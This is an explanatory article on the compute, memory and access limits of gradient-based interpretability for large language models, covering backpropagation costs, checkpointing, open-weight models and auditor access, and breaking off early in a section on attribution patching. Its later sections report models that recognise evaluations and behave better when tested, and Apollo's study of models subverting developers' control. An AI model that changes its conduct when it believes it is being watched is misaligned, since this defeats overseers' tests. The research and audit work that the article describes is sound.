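# Compute constraints on gradient-based interpretability of large neural networks

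## What a backward pass through a large model costs

Gradient-based interpretability is a group of methods for explaining what happens inside a neural network. A researcher picks a number that the network produces, such as its score for a particular next word, and uses calculus to work out how small changes elsewhere in the network would affect that number. Large derivatives indicate which parts of the computation, or which pieces of training data, mattered most for the output. Engineers use the same calculus to train networks, and standard software automates it. The calculation takes very little computation on a small network, but on language models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, memory, processing time and storage determine which analyses a research group can run.

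Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block contains a few dozen attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by another matrix. Each block adds its output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. The intermediate values the model computes from a text are its activations, which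 vary with the input.

A forward pass runs the model from input to output. A backward pass runs backpropagation, which starts from a chosen output and applies the chain rule layer by layer in reverse to compute the derivatives of that output with respect to the activations and weights that produced it. Interpretability research uses two kinds of derivative. An activation gradient is the derivative of the chosen output with respect to an activation, and it indicates which part of the computation mattered on this input, such as a particular attention head at a particular token. A parameter gradient is the derivative of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted some text, with respect to the weights. It indicates how training on that text would change the model, so researchers use it to trace behaviour back to training data. The choice of gradient greatly affects the computing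 resources needed, because a parameter gradient has as many entries as the model has weights.

### Operations per token

Researchers measure compute in FLOPs, which are single floating-point additions or multiplications. A dense model uses all of its N parameters on every token. Its forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early source of this estimate, estimated that the backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, or about 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token.

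The backward pass costs double because it performs two multiplications for each one in the forward pass. Take a single layer that turns an input vector x into y = Wx. Backpropagation reaches this layer with ȳ, the derivative of the chosen output with respect to y, and computes

x̄ = Wᵀȳ  and  W̄ = ȳxᵀ.

The backward pass needs x̄, the activation gradient, to continue to earlier layers. W̄ is the parameter gradient for this matrix, and no other layer depends on it. Each product takes as many operations as the forward multiplication. A researcher who wants only activation gradients can therefore freeze the weights and skip W̄, so the backward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token instead of 4N. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same count to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices, and finds that LoRA takes slightly more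 than two thirds of the FLOPs of full training.

For a model of 70 billion parameters, a forward pass over a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Computing activation gradients doubles the total, and also computing parameter gradients triples it. The A100, an NVIDIA processor common in research clusters, peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, so even the tripled total is less than 1.5 seconds of one chip's time at full speed. Actual run times follow these ratios only loosely. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, timed a forward and backward pass of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, at 1.39 seconds with all weights trainable and 1.13 seconds when they computed only the derivative with respect to the input. The saving was 19 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from the FLOP count.

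The rule of 2N leaves out the matrix products in attention that involve no weights. Each head multiplies queries by keys, both of which it computes from the activations, and uses the resulting scores to weight the values. The FLOPs for these products grow with the square of the prompt length. *LazyFlash* (2026) counts two such products in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, and freezing the weights removes none of them. On very long prompts, the backward pass therefore takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, even if a researcher wants only activation gradients. The effect is slight on short prompts. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, gives the ratio of these products' FLOPs to all other FLOPs as T/8D, where T is the number of tokens and D is the width of the residual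 stream. At a width of 8,192, the ratio is under 2 per cent for 1,024 tokens, and these products take more FLOPs than everything else only beyond about 64,000 tokens.

Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the quadratic growth in general. Alman and Song (2024), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Gradient Computation for Training Large Language Models*, proved that computing the gradient of a one-layer attention network is subject to nearly the same limits as computing its forward pass. An almost linear-time algorithm exists in some parameter regimes, but in the rest, no algorithm is truly faster than quadratic unless a popular hypothesis in complexity theory is false.

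For a single prompt, then, arithmetic is seldom the obstacle, but it becomes one when a method needs many passes. Each backward pass differentiates one number, so the number of passes depends on how many outputs the researcher wants to differentiate. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews, identifies the tokens that an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. It uses a matrix containing the derivative of every entry of the final layer's vector with respect to every entry of the earlier one, averaged over many prompts and positions. Ordinary backpropagation computes this matrix one row at a time. In a 70-billion-parameter model of width 8,192, each 1,024-token prompt in the average would take 8,192 backward passes, or about an hour on an A100 at peak speed. Once the matrix has been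 computed, applying it to a new activation takes one multiplication.

### What has to stay in memory

Memory is often a tighter constraint than time. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight occupies 140 GB, and an A100 GPU has at most 80 GB of memory. A forward pass alone needs fairly little memory beyond the weights, because the software can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. If a backward pass will follow, the software must keep the values needed to compute the gradients. For example, the derivative of sin x is cos x, so a program that computes sin x must keep x until the backward pass uses it (PyTorch, 2025). These saved values accumulate during the forward pass, and memory use typically peaks just as the backward pass begins.

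Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up these saved values for a standard transformer. With s tokens in a prompt, b prompts at a time, a residual stream of width h and a attention heads, each layer saves

sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes.

The MLP block accounts for 19 of the 34, mainly because its hidden vector is four times as wide as the residual stream and the software saves it both before and after the nonlinear function. Two normalization steps, which rescale the vectors ahead of each block, account for 4. The attention block accounts for the remaining 11, which cover the inputs to its weight matrices, the queries, keys and values, and a small mask for dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero. The term 5as/h covers the attention matrices. Each head has its own, with one row and one column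 per token, and the software saves it before and after dropout, along with another mask.

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 heads. For a transformer with these dimensions and one prompt of 1,024 tokens, the ratio as/h is 8, so the bracket comes to 74. Each layer stores 0.62 GB, and all 80 layers store about 50 GB, more than half of which is attention matrices. A prompt four times as long would need about 520 GB, more than ten times as much.

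The formula describes training, and an analysis with frozen weights can use less memory. The expression for the activation gradient, x̄ = Wᵀȳ, contains W but not x, so the software doesn't need to save the inputs to weight matrices. It must still save the inputs to the nonlinear functions and normalization steps, as well as the queries, keys, values and attention matrices, because these multiply one another. Dropout is off during analysis, so its masks and duplicate copies aren't needed either. Removing the unneeded items from the count of Korthikanti and colleagues leaves sbh(18 + 2as/h) bytes per layer, or 23 GB for the example.

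Software does not always achieve this saving. Bhatia and Dangel found that PyTorch already discards the inputs of frozen fully connected layers, which make up most of a language model, as long as the user marks the weights as needing no gradient. However, it kept the inputs of the convolution layers in image networks even when the weights were marked this way. ResNet-101, an image classifier, used 7.83 GiB of memory whether they requested derivatives for all weights or only for the input image. Their replacement layers reduced memory use in the input-only case to 5.24 GiB. Whatever the software, frozen weights still occupy memory, and, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out in a comparison of fine-tuning costs, backpropagation must still pass through the frozen network to reach its earlier layers.

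Recent architectures can need more or less memory than the formula predicts. Llama 3 70B, whose dimensions appear in How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, has 64 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, which reduces the memory for saved keys and values by a factor of eight. Its gated MLP block computes two hidden vectors of 28,672 entries each and multiplies them entry by entry, and the backward pass needs both vectors. How To Scale Your Model counts roughly 20 intermediate vectors per layer for a transformer with such a block. At 16 bits per entry, they take about 40sbh bytes, compared with 34sbh in the formula. Both figures exclude the attention matrices.

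Practice has changed most in how those matrices are handled. A fused attention kernel is a program that carries out all the steps of attention together, on small blocks that fit in the processor's fastest memory. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced the best-known one. It gives the exact result without storing the full attention matrix, and it recomputes the blocks the backward pass needs. Its memory use grows linearly with prompt length, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), though its FLOPs remain quadratic. With frozen weights and a fused kernel, the example's saved activations take up about 13 GB.

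Fused kernels have a drawback for interpretability because they don't build the attention matrix, which some methods need to read which tokens a head attended to or to take derivatives with respect to the attention weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a manual page for a popular model library, describes a setting that switches between fused kernels and the basic version, which does build the matrix, without reloading the model. A researcher can also use both in the same model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) traces the reasoning of models that handle both images and text back to regions of the image. It uses standard attention in the layers that connect text to image, where it has to read the attention weights, and FlashAttention in the text-only layers.

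Methods that differentiate a gradient run into a related difficulty, since they must backpropagate through the backward pass of attention. *GradMem* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, needed custom routines for this step. These reduced peak memory from about 60 GB to 30 GB for GPT-2, a small model, on batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

### Recomputing activations

Activation checkpointing saves more memory than any of these measures. During the forward pass, the software keeps only the input to each layer and discards the other activations. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software reruns that layer from its stored input to recompute the missing activations, then discards them after use. The stored inputs take 2sbh bytes per layer, or 1.3 GB in total for the example's 80 layers. The layer being recomputed adds at most 0.6 GB.

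| Saved for the backward pass (70 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens) | Bytes per layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, as in training | sbh(34 + 5as/h) | 50 GB |
| Frozen weights, no dropout | sbh(18 + 2as/h) | 23 GB |
| Frozen weights, no dropout, fused attention | 20sbh | 13 GB |
| Layer inputs only, with checkpointing | 2sbh | 1.3 GB |

Recomputing activations requires one extra forward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues observed 30 to 40 per cent more running time when they trained models this way, close to the one third that the FLOP count predicts (2N on top of 6N). An analysis that computes only activation gradients starts from 4N, so the extra pass adds about half. The extra time is still worthwhile when the program would otherwise run out of memory.

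Partial recomputation adds less compute. Korthikanti and colleagues proposed recomputing only the attention matrices, which take up a lot of memory but need little compute to rebuild. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, they calculated that this would save 70 per cent of activation memory for 2.7 per cent more FLOPs. The PyTorch team reports halving the activation memory of a transformer by keeping the results of matrix multiplications and recomputing only the operations that act on one entry at a time.

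Checkpointing does not reduce the memory needed for parameter gradients, which depends on the size of the model, not the length of the prompt. For the example model, these gradients take up another 140 GB at 16 bits, and a method that keeps a separate gradient for every training example needs that much for each one. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) used two methods to score the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. The method based on parameter gradients took 585 seconds and 13.8 GB of memory at its peak, while the one based on forward passes alone took 12 seconds and 7.4 GB. The experiment did not measure how the memory was divided, but weights and gradients at two bytes per value would account for about 12 GB of the 13.8 GB. The backward pass alone cannot explain so large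 a difference in time, so the two procedures must also have differed in how they ran.

### Splitting, moving and shrinking the weights

None of this helps if the weights do not fit on one processor. Engineers then usually shard the model, splitting it across several processors. Two 80 GB chips can hold the example's 140 GB of weights with 20 GB to spare, which is enough for a backward pass with checkpointing but not for one that saves all 50 GB of activations. Engineers shard models in two main ways. Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into pieces so that all processors work on the same layer at once. The processors must exchange results within every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, so engineers usually confine this technique to a small group of chips with very fast connections, such as those inside one server. Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different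 processors. It needs less communication, but on a single prompt each processor sits idle while the others work. Running a model too large for one server requires several machines and the engineering to connect them, which is one reason for researchers to share a hosted copy.

Offloading keeps the weights in ordinary computer memory or on disk and copies each layer to the processor when needed. This can make a large model fit on a single chip, though Sebastian Raschka warns that the transfers can make it much slower. A backward pass adds to the delay because the layers must be copied to the processor once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. Processing many prompts in each round reduces the transfer time per prompt but uses more activation memory.

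Quantization stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The example model then takes up 70 or 35 GB, and at 4 bits it fits on one A100 with room for activations. But the researcher is now explaining a slightly different model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of several open models with the 16-bit originals. Quantization barely changed the models' confidence or the number of "dead" neurons. It did change the results of attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. The smaller models had more important neurons after quantization, and the larger ones had fewer.

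Quantization seems to change explanations more in some architectures than in others, at least for image classifiers. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) tested Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that highlights the image regions behind a classification. At 4 bits, its maps correlated with the originals at 0.975 for DenseNet-161 but only 0.593 for EfficientNet-B0. These figures may not hold for language models, but they suggest checking a gradient-based finding from a quantized model at full precision before attributing it to the original.

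Mixture-of-experts models need more memory relative to compute than dense models do. They replace the single MLP block in a layer with many alternative ones, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on any token, with 8 active experts per layer. Compute depends on the active parameters and weight memory on the total, so a forward pass takes about 6 billion FLOPs per token while the weights occupy 60 GB. A long prompt will probably use most of the experts at some point, so a researcher cannot safely skip loading any of them. Gradients pass only through the experts that the router selected, so they carry no information about what the others would have done.

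### Methods that avoid the backward pass

Activations have to be saved because the backward pass needs them. Forward-mode differentiation avoids this by computing derivatives during the forward pass. The researcher first chooses a direction, which is a particular combination of small changes to the weights or activations, and the software computes each activation together with its rate of change in that direction. *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025) estimates that such a pass takes roughly twice the memory and time of an ordinary forward pass. But each pass gives the slope in only one direction, so a full gradient over n quantities takes n passes. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for preferring backpropagation when n is large. Zeroth-order methods are cruder and skip differentiation. They run the model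 twice with slightly different weights and divide the difference in the loss by the size of the change.

Researchers have taken an interest in both approaches as ways to fine-tune large models on modest hardware. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, argued that earlier studies had overstated the methods' advantages by comparing them with plain backpropagation, without checkpointing. They included checkpointing in their own comparison, which covered seven tasks and mostly used billion-parameter models in which they trained only small LoRA matrices on top of frozen 4-bit weights. The table gives their results for the basic version of each method on Llama 3.1 8B, trained to sort news articles into four topics.

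| Method | Accuracy | Peak memory | FLOPs per step | FLOPs until training converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 94.2% | 11.7 GB | 434 trillion | 0.65 × 10¹⁸ |
| Forward mode | 80.5% | 12.2 GB | 432 trillion | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Zeroth order | 73.6% | 6.0 GB | 289 trillion | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Plain backpropagation ran out of memory on the same 48 GB processor at this batch size. With checkpointing, it used no more memory than forward mode. Zeroth-order training used about half as much memory as checkpointed backpropagation, but it took nearly four times the total compute and ended about 20 percentage points less accurate. Averaging over ten random directions per step narrowed the accuracy gap but multiplied the compute per step by ten.

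The convergence figures apply only to fine-tuning, because training repeats thousands of gradient steps, whereas an analysis usually computes a gradient once. The instabilities that Panchal and colleagues traced to the interaction between forward mode and AdamW, a common training algorithm, also apply only to fine-tuning. The memory and compute figures for a single pass apply to interpretability too, as does the reason for the low accuracy. The variance of a gradient estimated from n random directions is proportional to (d + 1)/n, where d is the number of quantities in the gradient. Panchal and colleagues kept d small by training few parameters. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the residual stream alone holds about 670 million activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. One backward pass gives the derivative with respect to all of them, without sampling noise.

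Forward mode is better when the researcher wants the effect of one direction on many outputs. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses a forward-mode product to compute how moving an activation along a given direction shifts the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, then uses backpropagation to map that shift back onto the activation. These two passes avoid building a table of derivatives that has a row for each vocabulary entry, which would be inefficient.

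Activation patching is an interpretability method closely related to zeroth-order methods. A researcher replaces the activation of one component, such as an attention head at one token position, with its value on another prompt, then runs the model again to see how the output changes. This measures the exact effect of the replacement, whereas a derivative gives only a linear estimate. Patching needs no saved activations for a backward pass, but the model must run forward again for each component tested.

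## Which models researchers study, and why the weights must be open

Activation patching requires researchers to read and overwrite values inside the model, though it needs no derivatives. Backpropagation also requires the weights. The companies with the most capable models sell neither kind of access, so outside researchers work almost entirely on open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run.

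### What a commercial interface returns

A company usually sells access to its model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends a prompt to the company's servers and receives text. Some APIs also return the probabilities of a few of the most likely next tokens. A researcher can use these to rank the words of a prompt by importance, replacing one word at a time and recording how the probability of the answer changes, which takes one forward pass per word. The ranking does not show which heads or neurons contributed to the answer.

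Customers who can reach a model only through a text interface can't use activation or gradient methods, because they have neither the model's weights nor its activations. Zeroth-order gradient estimates don't help, because they require a small change to a weight or an activation, and customers can change only the text, one whole token at a time.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two barriers to research, the lack of transparent access to models and the lack of computing resources. Open weights remove only the first barrier. Anyone can download Llama 3 70B, but researchers still need the hardware to run it.

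### A survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also measured which models interpretability researchers had used. They started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed works without experiments on models, such as surveys, tutorials and software reports, then papers that studied only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, and finally papers from before 2019. That left 184 papers.

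For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a four-option multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They took the scores from two public leaderboards and averaged the two when a model appeared on both. A few models, mostly older BERT-type ones, had no score on either, so the group estimated one from models of similar size.

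Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied no model that scored 40 per cent or more. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. Few papers used models that scored 70 per cent or more, although several such models could be downloaded by the end of the period. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight language model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

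Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that a shortage of capable open models could explain only part of this, and that engineering and infrastructure problems probably also contributed. They wrote that a laboratory with A100 or H100 chips can manage models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that larger models are much harder to work with. A model of 530 billion parameters takes about 1 TB of memory at 16 bits, so it has to run on several machines, and the researcher must adapt the experiment's code to the sharding and quantization used to run it.

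However, the survey recorded what people studied but not why. The researchers who ran it were also presenting a service that lets many people share one copy of a large model, so they had a stake in the answer. Hardware limits also explain the 40 per cent line poorly. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model released in September 2023, scores about 60 per cent on MMLU, and its weights take up less than 15 GB at 16 bits. From then on, anyone with a single A100 could study a model well above the line. Publication delays must account for some of the papers below it, since a paper published in 2023 may report experiments begun in 2022. But hardware cannot have forced many researchers to stay below 40 per cent in 2024. Hardware limits are a much better explanation for the scarcity of work on models above 70 billion parameters.

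The choice of papers may also have biased the result. A review cites work that has had time to become known, which favours older papers and older models. Recording only the largest model in each paper has the opposite effect, because in many papers most of the experiments use smaller models.

### Other reasons to choose a small model

Researchers study small models partly because they run faster. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, so a forward pass takes less than a five-hundredth of the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter model. A researcher still working out what to measure may run an experiment hundreds of times before getting it right, so compute limits even groups that own enough hardware to run a large model once.

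Small models also have better tools. Several software libraries provide their own versions of common networks, with built-in points where a researcher can read or change activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues observe that mixing the experiment's code with the network's code mainly makes the code untidy when the model is small. With a large model, the researcher also has to deploy and store it.

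Studying a familiar model also lets researchers compare their results with earlier work. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They identified the attention heads responsible, so a researcher with a new method can check whether it finds the same heads. Large models have few such worked examples, so an error in a new method is harder to spot.

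Researchers deliberately use small models to study some questions. In November 2026 Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, released Olmicro, a suite of five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The models share an architecture and a training recipe, and Ai2 published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) so researchers can follow how an ability develops across sizes and over time. Ai2 presents the suite as a successor to Pythia, a similar set from 2023 that researchers have used heavily. Training a matched suite at 70 billion parameters would cost far more, so budget still has some influence on the design.

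The survey ends in 2024, so its percentages predate today's open models. Researchers do study larger models. In *Probing and steering evaluation awareness*, Nguyen trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on activations from Llama 3.3 70B. The probes distinguished prompts that resembled a test from prompts that resembled real use, and they generalized across several datasets. This one project doesn't show how common work at that size is. It also needed only forward passes through the large model, because training a probe doesn't change the model's weights.

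### Open-weight models in late 2026

Since the survey, the largest open models have outgrown most laboratories' hardware. The leading one in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives its size as 3 trillion parameters. That figure is probably rounded, because *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion. K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 104 billion parameters on each token, according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The website Brain Drip lists the sizes of two smaller mixture-of-experts models from early 2026, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5.

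The table compares these with two dense models from Meta. Llama 3.1 405B was the most capable open-weight model at the time of the survey. The chip counts cover the weights but not the activations.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 16 bits | 80 GB chips needed | FLOPs per token, forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 140 billion |
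| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 810 billion |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 10 billion | 460 GB | 6 | 20 billion |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 1,490 GB | 19 | 80 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 billion | 104 billion | 5,600 GB | 70 | 208 billion |

Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about a quarter as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B but about seven times as much memory. A research group could easily supply the compute for a forward and backward pass on one prompt, but not the memory to hold the weights. A common research server has eight 80 GB chips, or 640 GB, and at 16 bits the model would fill nearly nine such servers. Quantizing it to 4 bits reduces the weights to 1.4 TB, still more than two of these servers can hold. A server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips has over 2 TB of memory and could hold the 4-bit version, though quantization might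 change the explanations.

Groups with less hardware must use less capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best models that run on different amounts of hardware, using a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In September 2026, the best model that ran on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that ran on a single GPU scored 23 points below. These figures are for generating text, and gradient work on the same hardware may require an even smaller model.

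Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
- Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which combines many benchmarks.
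- Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from data on how long a software task models can complete.
- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not available online.

The last result suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because the models' developers tune for the tests or because the questions have leaked into training data. Comparing models on a single date can also mislead. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).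 Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable, but developers of closed models had also released stronger ones in the meantime.

Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, so a researcher with enough hardware can study models about as capable as the best closed ones of early 2026. A shortage of capable open models is therefore a weaker explanation for small-model research than it was in 2023, and limited memory is a stronger one. How much researchers lose by studying only small models depends on whether their findings also hold for large ones.

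### Weights without training data

Most open-weight releases are not fully open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for an account of the training data, and Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable releases it checked met this requirement. A few developers publish more. Ai2 releases data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its models, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

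Access to a model's training data and checkpoints hardly matters for activation gradients, which researchers can compute from the weights and a prompt of their choosing, but it matters a great deal for parameter gradients. A method that traces a behaviour back to the training examples behind it needs those examples, which the final weights don't include. Researchers who want to know when a behaviour appeared also need the checkpoints.

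Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Ai2's openly published data and code for post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model responds) to predict how training would change the model's behaviour. It then traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes, as Ai2 reported in September 2026. Nobody outside Moonshot could do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, however many chips they had, unless Moonshot also released its training data.

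### Who can look inside closed models

A developer's own staff face neither barrier. Anthropic, for instance, has published results about the internals of its Claude models, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects several of them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal vectors associated with recognizing a test in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. Anthropic has ample hardware and applies these methods to its largest models, which is some evidence that outside researchers would do the same if they could, although a company also has its own reasons to examine its products.

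Until recently, outside assessors worked mainly with text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. This is much more access than an ordinary API gives, but a chain of thought is still output, and assessors can read it without seeing the model's activations.

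In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team what the company called "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the evaluators and the company understand about its systems. "Employee-like" leaves unclear whether the team may run its own analyses of activations and gradients, since many employees of an AI company never do so.

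OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what each will do. Only Goodfire's part mentions model internals. Its interpretability researchers will analyse them on the company's own platform, chiefly to monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

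The other three agreements are mostly about behaviour:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Its team of six has four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can generate text from checkpoints of that run and read the records of OpenAI's monitors.
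- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, over six weeks, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Apollo Research will have access to selected checkpoints, along with tools and compute for independent tests. A checkpoint is a complete set of weights, so a backward pass would be technically possible, but it is unclear from the quoted description whether the terms allow one. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the whole programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

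Such arrangements also limit what other researchers can learn. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR was free to state its main conclusions. OpenAI can likewise ask Apollo Research to remove confidential material. An interpretability result published on these terms may be correct, but other researchers can't rerun the calculation to check it, as anyone with the hardware could if the model's weights were open.

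### The argument over access for auditors

The case for opening closed models to auditors rests on the limits of testing behaviour alone. Apollo Research's summary of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper it wrote with academic researchers, contrasts black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, with white-box methods, which examine the model itself. The summary argues that an auditor who understands why a model behaved well can be more confident that the model will keep behaving well.

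By 2026 there was a more pressing argument for open weights. Many models can now recognize a test, and some behave better when they do. When Apollo Research removed passages about possibly being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent of cases. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A model may also recognize a test without writing so. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview found written signs of this recognition in 0.8 per cent of cases, but probes and a tool that translates activations into text found unwritten signs in 6.5 per cent.

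Only the Mythos Preview result bears directly on internals, because the o3 experiment required control over just the written reasoning. The 6.5 per cent figure is no more reliable than the probes used to produce it. Still, an auditor with access to text alone probably could not have produced any estimate of unwritten recognition.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. This list doesn't include gradients. Apollo Research points out, however, that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI counts activations, gradients and token scores as part of adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators, where appropriate. It argues that outsiders should get the same access as the in-house team unless the company can show that they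 don't need it. Apollo Research conducts such evaluations professionally and would benefit from this rule, but its argument doesn't depend on who performs them.

Developers give two main reasons for withholding information. Anthropic says that some of it would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons apply especially to weights, because a company cannot recall them once they are public. Moonshot was concerned enough about misuse to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before it released the weights, as Maier describes.

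Companies also have a reason not to return activations through a public API: customers could use them to calculate the weights. If a layer computes y = Wx, a customer who collects enough pairs of x and y can solve for W. At a width of 8,192, this takes 8,192 independent vectors, one for each token in eight prompts of 1,024 tokens. Rounding the activations would make the result less accurate, but the customer could compensate by using more prompts. Repeating the procedure for each layer would reveal much of the model.

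These are strong reasons not to publish weights or sell raw activations to anyone who asks, but weaker reasons not to let a few vetted auditors run their analyses on the company's own machines and take away only the results. Apollo Research proposes isolated environments for this purpose but concedes that the technical details still need to be worked out. The agreement with Goodfire suggests that OpenAI considers the security risk manageable, at least with a contractor whose first duty is to report to OpenAI.

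## Attribution patching: one backward pass in place of billions of forward passes

For activation patching, a researcher usually chooses two prompts that differ in one detail. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris". To study how the model recalls the location of the Colosseum, the researcher treats the first as the clean prompt and the second as the contrasting prompt, and then takes these steps:

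1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the activation of one component with its saved value.
3. Let the later layers compute their results from the altered activation, and record how far the score for "Rome" falls relative to "Paris".
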